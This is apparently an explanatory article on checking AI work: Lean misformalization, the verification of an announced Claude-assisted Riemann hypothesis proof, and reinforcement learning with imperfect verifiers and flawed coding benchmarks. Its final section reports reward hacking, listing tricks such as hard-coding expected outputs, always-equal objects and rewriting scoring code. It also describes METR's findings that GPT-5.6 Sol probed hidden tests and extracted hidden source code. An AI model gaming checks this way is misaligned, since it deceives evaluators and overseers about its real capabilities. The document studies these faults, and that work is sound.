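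B has no valid proof, so a prover will fail, and one that also attempts disproofs will soon find the empty set as a counterexample. C has a one-step proof, which the kernel rightly accepts. A developer who treats a successful proof as evidence of a good translation will therefore discard B and keep C. For a system such as AlphaProof, C is merely an easy exercise, but it does harm when somebody files it in a library as the extreme value theorem or counts it as a solved problem in a test of mathematical ability.

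### How often translations go wrong

Expert reviewers rejected 40% of AlphaProof's translations of 50 olympiad problems. In a pilot study of 400 outputs from another translation system, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of its translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. Four kinds of error, including reordered quantifiers (as in C), missing assumptions (as in B) and wrong types, accounted for 94% of the faulty translations.

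*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate of unfaithful translation for a system that lets undergraduates write linear algebra proofs in ordinary language. The system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and turns the result into feedback the student can read. Two researchers who knew the course reviewed the translations of 137 proofs, and the instructor settled their disagreements. They judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). These were single steps in proofs of problems the developers had prepared for, so the 2% is weak evidence of how well a model translates an unfamiliar theorem.

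In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions no longer matched and Lean could not compile the step as written. The software had been instructed to preserve mistakes, but it retried until its translation compiled, and so corrected the error without telling the student. Any translation system that retries until Lean accepts the result has the same bias towards well-formed and provable statements, and a training reward for compiling would strengthen that bias.

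Published benchmarks, which developers use to compare provers, contain misformalizations too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* covers 13 versions of five popular benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and Lean could confirm the defect in 398 of them, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. Neither number is an error rate, because many versions share the same problems and most findings are only warnings. The checks also can't detect the error in a statement like C, which is true and has consistent assumptions.

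Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The identity (a − b) + b = a, which holds on paper for any two numbers, therefore fails in Lean's natural numbers when a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3. A formal statement can also contain contradictory assumptions. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench assumed that no number below N was a period of a certain sequence, but the formal definition of a period made this impossible to satisfy. A prover could therefore solve the problem by using the contradiction, without doing the intended mathematics.

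Sometimes the source problem is wrong, and a faithful translation would preserve the mistake. A problem in ProverBench gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation and has u = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The left side of the formula should be u + x√3.

### Automatic checks on meaning

Back-translation is the easiest check to explain to someone who doesn't read Lean. A model turns the formal statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. LeanSide's back-translator sees the Lean code but not the student's proof, so it can't just repeat what the student meant. The students knew too little Lean to write even a simple proof, but their judgments matched the experts' on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. A back-translation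 can still hide an error if the formal statement resembles a familiar theorem and the model describes it in that theorem's usual words. For example, a model could naturally describe version B as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum."

A judge model compares the informal and formal statements directly. A counterexample search uses only the formal statement, either trying concrete values in it or trying to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. For a subtraction a − b, the checkers used in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* try to prove that b is no larger than a and report a warning if they fail. A counterexample shows that the formal statement is false, but someone still has to find out whether the error came from the translator or the source.

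If an expert's translation G is available, a prover can try to show that a new translation F is equivalent to it. But a proof of equivalence doesn't show that F and G mean the same thing. Any two provable statements are equivalent, because one can prove each without using the other. Versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are both provable, so Lean can also prove that A holds if and only if C does. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness, taken literally, admits C, because it requires only that F be provably equivalent to nearly all the translations that competent mathematicians would accept.

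An equivalence proof is therefore informative only if the prover is too weak to prove either side from scratch. AlphaProof's developers ran their equivalence checks on a version of the system with little computing power, and Mohammad and Sheikh allow only simple tactics and 30 seconds for each question. Better provers would make this check less informative unless developers kept such limits.

Mohammad and Sheikh's own method needs no expert translation. A model reads the informal claim and writes *probes*, which are statements that should either follow from the claim or imply it. Lean tests whether the formal version has the same relations to these probes. Probes that imply the claim are needed because a formal statement that is too strong still has all the consequences of the intended one. To find useful probes, a program introduces an error into the claim, for example by dropping an assumption,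 and the model looks for statements that distinguish the altered version from the original.

They compared the methods on statements with known errors, with each method set to reject at most about 3% of the faithful ones:

| Check | Altered statements detected | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement have correct types? | 11% | 1 |
| Can a prover prove it? | 41% | 18 |
| Back-translation | 59% | 4 |
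| Judge model | 63% | 2 |
| Probes aimed at likely errors | 90% | 26 |

The comparison is biased towards the probes because they target the same kinds of alteration that mechanical rules made to the statements. A test on 384 real outputs from a translation model is better evidence that the method works, and its lead over judge models is still large. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 for judge models and 0.81 between two experts.

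The theory behind the method is less convincing. If each probe exposes an error with probability α, then k independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − α)^k. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at 0.31 for errors involving types, so eight probes should miss about 5% of these. But with a budget of 32 probes, the method missed 34%. Either the probes tend to miss the same errors, or the final score allows too many failed probes. The workshop paper also reports some numbers carelessly. Its abstract gives the 41% as the result for type checking, and the parts of its test set add up to 2,132 statements where the text says 2,183.

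### Why people still review the statements

If a translator gets 19% of statements wrong, as in the pilot study, 190 of 1,000 translations are faulty. A check that catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 3% of the rest accepts about 806 statements, of which 20, or 2.5%, are faulty. With the judge model's detection rate, about 8% of the accepted statements are faulty. Either error rate may be acceptable for practice problems. But even 2.5% is too high a chance that the formal version of a celebrated theorem means something else, and in a benchmark such errors can distort the comparison between provers.

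Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using their method to decide what experts should look at first, and advise against using it to replace experts. A person reviews statements with middling scores. Mohammad and Sheikh also use the score to choose among several translations, which cut the share of faulty ones from 19.4% to 10.3% with four candidates and to 8.7% with eight. Training a translator on the score would be riskier, because it would also reward errors that the probes miss.

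For Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, people carefully review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and Comparator checks the solutions automatically. This is a sensible use of human attention, because one review of a statement covers every proof submitted afterwards.

Reviewers also make mistakes, even when misformalization is their subject. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* cites the Lean version of a textbook exercise as an example of a missing assumption. The exercise is to prove that, for a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, there is a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and that T maps onto the whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The paper calls this assumption necessary, but the theorem holds without it. By the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, every subspace has a complement,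 and any complement of the null space will do as U. The Lean version is therefore a more general theorem than the textbook's.

Mohammad and Sheikh make the opposite mistake. One translation changed the claim that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective into a claim about monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. This change makes a true statement false, but they treat it as a harmless difference of convention that no probe could detect. For example, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 form a monoid under the operation "keep the larger". The map that sends 0 to 0 and both 1 and 2 to 1 respects this operation, and its kernel is trivial because only 0 goes to 0. But the map is not injective, because 1 and 2 have the same image. A counterexample search could have found this, which is a good reason to run automatic checks even where an expert makes the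 final decision.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Instead of a paper, he published a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines of code. The files also proved a generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Nobody could read the proof, so confidence in it had to come from the checkers and from the few lines that stated the result.

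The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Where the real part is 1 or less, this sum no longer defines the function. Mathematicians extend the function to every s except 1 by *analytic continuation*, which means finding the only complex-differentiable function that agrees with the sum where the sum converges. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

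The Riemann hypothesis would be easy to misstate in Lean. Mathlib gives an infinite sum of complex numbers the value 0 if it does not converge absolutely. If somebody defined ζ(s) only as the sum of 1/nˢ, ζ(0.3) would be 0, which would quickly disprove the formal statement. If they considered only values of s with real part greater than 1, where the sum converges, the statement would be vacuously true because ζ has no zeros there.

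Mathlib already contained a careful formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann zeta*, a post on the Lean users' forum, Loeffler (2023) announced that he had formalized, in about 800 lines, the zeta function's analytic continuation and the equation relating its values at s and 1 − s. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a wider project that includes a formal statement of the hypothesis. In Mathlib's statement, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because ζ is undefined there, but a Lean function must still have a value at that point.

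Other proofs in Mathlib support this definition of ζ. They show that the function agrees with the sum for real parts greater than 1 and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so these proofs would have been impossible if the definition were wrong. Loeffler and Stoll did not attempt to prove their statement of the hypothesis equivalent to an earlier one in Lean, but these theorems about ζ are arguably stronger support than agreement with another person's translation.

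The verdict on Alpöge's files came the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This joint statement applied four criteria from a post that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published eight days before the announcement:

1. The formal statement is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version.
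2. The library compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The library proves that statement. Members of the community wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the export, including two with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

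Many of the detailed results came from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. This comparison matters because someone could change what the theorem means by altering the definition of ζ in their own copy of Mathlib, while keeping the name `RiemannHypothesis`.

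Sutherland's own Comparator run and his replay of the export through Lean's kernel were still in progress on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. The joint statement had already reported success with both programs, so it presumably relied on other people's runs. Sutherland worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo for a separate check. Checking a proof with an agent from the company whose model produced it is awkward, but this is offset by others having reproduced the same results and by Rubinstein (2026) having published his scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so that anyone can repeat his check.

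The match with Mathlib's definition let the reviewers learn what the theorem meant from a short file that uses only definitions from a public library, instead of searching 17 million lines. The definition was also over a year old when Alpöge and Claude began serious work on the problem, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right here, but only because people had already worked to make sure that the formal statement said what was meant.

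According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested the statement's meaning by checking whether known equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis followed from the new theorem. Nobody had another way to prove these equivalents, so a misformalized, trivial version would not have been enough to derive them. The test works less well for the extreme value theorem, because a prover can establish most of its consequences without using it.

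### What the verification left to mathematicians

A verified proof need not explain anything. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medal winner James Maynard was excited by the result but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. Mathematicians immediately began working out how the argument works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. In outline, a difficult arithmetic part produces upper bounds on certain sums over prime numbers. An analytic part then shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would violate these bounds, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros on the other side.

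Rubinstein wrote a guide to the zeta function case with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two other estimates, and reduces the main inequality to thirteen claims in classical language. The guide does not fully prove any of the thirteen, so it depends on the Lean files for the hardest part.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Because the five theorem statements were unchanged, nobody had to review their meaning again. Rubinstein ran the new proof through Comparator and six kernels, which took five hours. He could not use Comparator's protective sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

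A checker also cannot decide whether the proof earns the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In December, the institute had not decided whether to award the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

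A human attempt, by Alessandro Maria Masullo, appeared on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the manuscript has 940 pages of ordinary mathematics and is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. Specialists will have to work through it by hand before they know whether it is right, whereas with Alpöge's proof, mathematicians knew within a day that the theorem was true and are now trying to learn why.

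### When the original question is unclear

Mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means. Many open problems have no such settled reading. Problem 728 in an online collection of questions by Paul Erdős concerns factorials, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. For a small number ε and a constant C, it asks whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b at least εn, such that

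a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, and a + b > n + C log n.

If a and b both equal n, both products are n! · n!, so the first divides the second. The sum a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. This two-line proof answers the question, and a kernel would rightly accept it, but it can hardly be what Erdős wanted to know. The wording also left unclear whether C was meant to be small or could be any constant.

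A literal Lean translation is faithful here and admits the same trivial solution, so comparing it with the informal statement would reveal no difference. People had to reconstruct a question worth asking, and they did so by also requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, which rules out a = n. This was a decision about what to ask, like the shop owner's decision about her voucher, but nobody could consult Erdős, who died in 1996. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, proved a version with this restriction. Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia had the same difficulty with other Erdős problems, giving correct answers to readings that nobody intended.

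### Proved software and the limits of its theorems

Lean can also prove things about programs, and the developers usually choose the statement to be proved. lean-zip is a data compression library written in Lean with extensive help from AI. Its central theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The proof covers every input up to a size limit, which ordinary testing could not do.

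Later testing still found bugs, but the theorem remained true because all of them were outside what the proofs covered. One was in the code that reads archive files, which had no proofs. A carefully made file could cause it to request far too much memory. Another was in Lean's runtime system, the lower-level software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

The round-trip theorem also leaves out much of what a user wants from such a library. A "compressor" that copies its input without shortening it satisfies the theorem, as long as the decompressor copies it back. The theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, so it allows any behaviour on a damaged or hostile file from elsewhere. Each of these gaps could be covered by another theorem, for example that the program never uses more than a given amount of memory, whatever file it receives. Somebody first has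 to think of the requirement and choose the limit.

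## Tests and answer keys as the judge

RLVR tests code the way most programmers do, by running it on some inputs and checking the output rather than proving it correct. For mathematics problems, it compares answers with an answer key. Both checks can score millions of outputs at low cost without anyone reading them, but they cover only part of what the person who set the task wanted.

### What the checker looks at

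A *unit test* runs a small piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected one. Usually an output earns 1 if it passes every test for its task and 0 otherwise. For the shop's voucher, a test might require that an order of 100 euros with a 10-euro voucher total 108. A correct patch passes, but so does a patch that returns 108 for every order or one that always takes 12 euros off after tax. A second test with a 20-euro voucher, which should give 96, catches both. Neither test covers a 10-euro voucher used on a 5-euro order, and the owner may not have thought about what should happen then.

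*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes unit tests as a black-box check that is less thorough than a proof checker and can pass wrong code or fail correct code. According to Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), MBPP, a popular collection of simple Python exercises, has only about three tests per exercise. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests.

An answer key needs a program that finds the final answer in the model's text and decides whether it equals the stored one. The second step is harder than it sounds. A crude checker that expects 1/3 may reject 12/36, a decimal, or a right answer with a few words around it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis of one mathematics training set in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker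 had marked wrong were right. (This is a share of the rejected responses. The share of right responses that the checker rejected could be higher or lower.)

An answer key also accepts right answers reached by faulty reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, points out that whether these count as false positives depends on what the reward is supposed to reflect. So nobody can state a checker's error rate without first deciding what the checker should measure.

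### Tasks that a model sets for itself

People normally write the tests and answer keys, and every new task needs a new one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid this by having a model invent tasks whose answers the Python interpreter can compute. Each task has a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1. The model can practise on it in three ways:

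- *Deduction*: given the program and the input 3, predict the output. Python has already computed 10, so it only needs to compare.
- *Abduction*: given the program and the output 10, find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the proposed input, so both 3 and −3 count as right.
- *Induction*: given some pairs such as 1→2 and 2→5, and a short description, write the program. Python runs the new program on further pairs that the model has not seen.

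One model both proposes the tasks and solves them. For deduction and abduction tasks, it proposes a program and an input, and running the program in Python gives the output. The software keeps a proposal only if the program runs without an error, uses no packages from a list of those that could damage the system, and gives the same output when run twice. The model receives a reward of 1 − s for a proposal, where s is its average success rate at solving that task, but no reward if it always or never succeeds. For example, it receives 0.875 for a task it solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solves seven times in eight.

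Zhao and colleagues applied their method, Absolute Zero, to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model for programming. The model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on tasks that people had selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had trained only on code. The comparison slightly favours Absolute Zero, because the other model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. From that same starting point, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8 by the paper's own figures, while the other model, trained on 57,000 selected problems, reached 48.6. That is still a strong result for a method that used no selected problems.

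People supplied a good deal to the system, despite the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle. The starting model had learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and Python's designers had already set the rules that determine what every program does. Zhao and colleagues chose the three task types and wrote the prompts, the reward formulas and the filters. They also supplied one seed program, which returns its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it.

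Deduction resembles chess in that the rules define the correct result. The right output is whatever the interpreter returns, so the answer the checker accepts cannot differ from the one intended. Induction is less clear-cut, since a program can match all the hidden input-output pairs and still differ from the original on other inputs. The reward covers only correctness and format. A version trained from Llama 3.1 8B occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

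### How much random error training can take

Suppose that a share q of a model's outputs is right. The verifier accepts a share TPR of the right outputs (the true positive rate) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). Its mistakes are otherwise random. The average reward is then

q · TPR + (1 − q) · FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · q.

If a checker accepts right outputs at a higher rate (TPR) than wrong ones (FPR), the average reward rises with q, the share of outputs that are right, and a model can increase its reward only by being right more often. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, each extra percentage point of right outputs adds 0.85 points of reward, compared with 1 point under an error-free checker. If the two rates are equal, the reward is the same however often the model is right. If FPR is greater, the reward rises as the model is right less often.

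*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for GRPO. After GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ, right outputs score J/σ higher than wrong ones on average, where J is TPR − FPR. When 5% of outputs are right, this gap is 4.6 for a perfect verifier and 2.9 for the verifier above, so learning starts at about 64% of the speed it would have with a perfect verifier. In the paper's model, learning ends in the same place with either verifier.

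False negatives, or correct outputs that the verifier rejects, matter most near the end of training, when nearly all outputs are correct and most rejections are therefore mistakes. Without false negatives, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, so doubling the number of steps cuts that share to a quarter. With any false negatives, it eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the steps only halves it.

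To check the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python while randomly flipping some of the verdicts. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Zhang describes experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which up to 15% random errors did little harm. However, a rising score does not prove that the verifier is informative. Zhang also cites work by Shao and colleagues in which purely random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark, because of a bias in the way GRPO limits the size of its updates.

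A verifier can be good enough to learn from and still be a poor guide to any single output. Take 1,000 outputs of which 5% are right, with the same TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%:

| | Outputs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 950 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92.5 |

The verifier gives the correct verdict on 95% of all outputs, but only 45 of the 92.5 outputs it accepts, or about 49%, are right. Wrong outputs are so common on a hard task that even if the verifier accepts only a small share of them, they can outnumber the right ones it accepts.

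Learning still works because a right output is 18 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If developers discarded everything the verifier rejected and the model learned to imitate the rest perfectly, 49% of its outputs would be right. A second round would raise that to 94%, provided the verifier's mistakes were again random.

### Errors that repeat

The second round helps only if its errors are independent of those in the first. Real tests repeat the same mistake whenever they run on the same program. If the 47.5 wrong outputs passed because the tests missed their bugs, they will all pass again, and the share of correct outputs will stay at 49% however often the developers repeat the procedure. The two cases started with the same TPR and FPR, so developers cannot predict the result of training from these rates alone.

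*Checking the Checkers* calls an error *systematic* if it depends on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce that property, but it cannot cause a random error.

In the worst case, any output with a certain property passes, even if its answer is wrong, so exploiting that property always earns a reward of 1. An honest, correct solution earns 0.9 on average because the verifier rejects one in ten, and an honest attempt that is right only 5% of the time earns about 0.09. Training therefore favours the exploit even over right answers. Before training, the exploit may appear in one output out of 100,000, too rarely to affect estimates of the false positive rate (FPR). As it spreads, the FPR climbs towards 100% while the true positive rate (TPR) stays at 90%. Once the FPR exceeds the TPR, J (TPR minus FPR) is negative, and training with a verifier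 that looked safe at the start moves the model away from right answers.

The KL penalty from the first section slows this down. Under its formula, the exploit's probability relative to right answers grows by a factor of e^(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 but 22,000 at β = 0.01. A rare exploit can take over when developers choose a small β or no penalty because they want the model to change a lot.

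*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with planted faults, including a verifier that accepts wrong answers if they contain a trigger such as the word "python". When this trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was delayed for a long time but did not collapse completely, and one model that had begun to collapse started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally. Differences in average reward would explain this pattern. A trigger that works 80% of the time earns an average reward of 0.8, which is more than a model gets from honest attempts when it is right half the time, but less than it gets once it can solve nearly every problem.

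Cai and colleagues tested a verifier with a milder fault. It accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected between 5% and 45% of right answers, depending on their format. It always gave the same answer the same verdict. In every format, it accepted right answers at least 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones (J ≥ 0.35), so the simple theory predicts slow but successful learning. Instead, a model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% afterwards.

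Cai and colleagues also tested a correction for developers who know the two error rates. It replaces each reward r with (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which equals the true reward on average. With an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 80%, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. Training with this correction reached 31.2% in the same experiment, and a variant that needs only the false negative rate reached 31.9%. These gains are large, but the correction may not explain all of them. GRPO's normalization would cancel this rescaling exactly, so the team had to insert the corrected values after that step, which changes the algorithm in another way as well.

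All of these faults were artificial. Zhang studied the faults that real tests already have, and chose the main analysis in advance to avoid picking a convenient one later. He trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP exercises, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests from MBPP+. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. On new exercises, however, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and the 95% upper bound on the advantage of the stronger tests was 0.75 points.

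The original tests rewarded 2,821 outputs that the extra tests rejected, and an audit confirmed real bugs in 48% of these. The extra tests may be at fault for some of the others, since some of those tests are themselves wrong. But the share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first few steps and did not grow, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. Training therefore rewarded errors the model already made but did not teach it to seek out more.

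This is reassuring about weak tests on easy exercises, but perhaps not about much else. The models were tiny by current standards and trained for only 400 steps, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale. Developers may find his method of identifying weak tests before training more useful. For each exercise, he drew 16 programs from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded.

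### Sampling until something passes

Developers can also use tests without any training, by asking a model for one program after another until one passes. If the tests accept some wrong programs, extra attempts cannot make the accepted program more reliable. The chance that it is right is

TPR · q / [TPR · q + FPR · (1 − q)],

and the number of attempts does not appear in this formula. In the example above, the chance is 49% whether the first success comes on the second attempt or the thousandth. More attempts only make it likelier that something passes.

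Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on MBPP and HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise, selected programs with the original tests, and checked the selected programs with the extended tests. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited computing, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. The models are old now, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests) on three sets of programming problems.

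The limit is more serious if a wrong program does damage. Suppose a right program scores 1 and a wrong one scores minus 1. If an accepted program has a 49% chance of being right, handing it over is worse on average than handing over nothing. With penalties of this kind, Stroebl and colleagues often found that the best number of attempts was below 10, and sometimes zero. Exercises that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard exercise is most likely to be a false positive. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in ways no test had measured, such as following instructions about names and line length.

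This affects training too, because developers often build training sets from outputs that passed a check. Stricter tests improve such a dataset more than collecting more samples from a weak model does.

### What audits of real tests found

People who examine automated tests closely tend to find many faults, usually after first blaming the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which coding agents revive old software. While building it, the researchers found 28 defects in their verifiers, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted incorrect work. They had initially blamed the model in all but one case. They caught some of the defects by running a known good program through the verifier, which showed that the required score was impossible to reach.

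One task was supposed to involve solving differential equations. The three strongest models wrote between 477 and 1,560 lines of real solver code, but the tests could be passed without it, so the scores are little evidence of whether a model can solve the equations. Training that rewards only the test result would not reinforce this extra work.

The largest published audits concern SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real software projects. Each task is based on an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) and the change programmers made to resolve it. The model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch must pass tests that fail on the old code, as well as tests that check whether everything else still works.

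SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three engineers on each. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve:

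- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. For one task in the project Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that fixes the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
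- The other 5.1% had various faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, and faulty tests are a common cause of failure, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

Some models solved tasks whose tests should have been almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A test that requires an unstated detail therefore rewards a model for having seen the solution before. If developers used such a test in training, it would reward the model for guessing what the original programmer happened to write.

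OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter marked 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

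This audit also found tests that were too lenient. The engineers named low coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents named it in only 4.1%. Lenient tests matter more for reward hacking than other faults do, and they are harder to notice because a failure prompts somebody to investigate and a pass usually doesn't. Rajan, whose audit Zhang cites, looked for them in SWE-bench Verified and a similar collection, and found that between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong patch.

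The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of this, and lucky guesses about hidden requirements may explain more. Copying is another explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

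### Models that attack the test

A weak test can reward code that is wrong by accident. Reward hacking goes further when the model manipulates the checker instead of doing the task. Programmed checkers can be manipulated in many ways, because the model's code often runs in the same process as the tests. Zhang lists tricks that other researchers have studied. A program can contain the expected outputs of known tests, or stop the whole process before any test can fail. It can return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. An agent that can edit files may rewrite the scoring code. Learned reward models and proof checkers also have weaknesses, but a test suite is unusually easy to manipulate when it runs in the same process as the code it checks.

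OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how far cheating can distort a measurement. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

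| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
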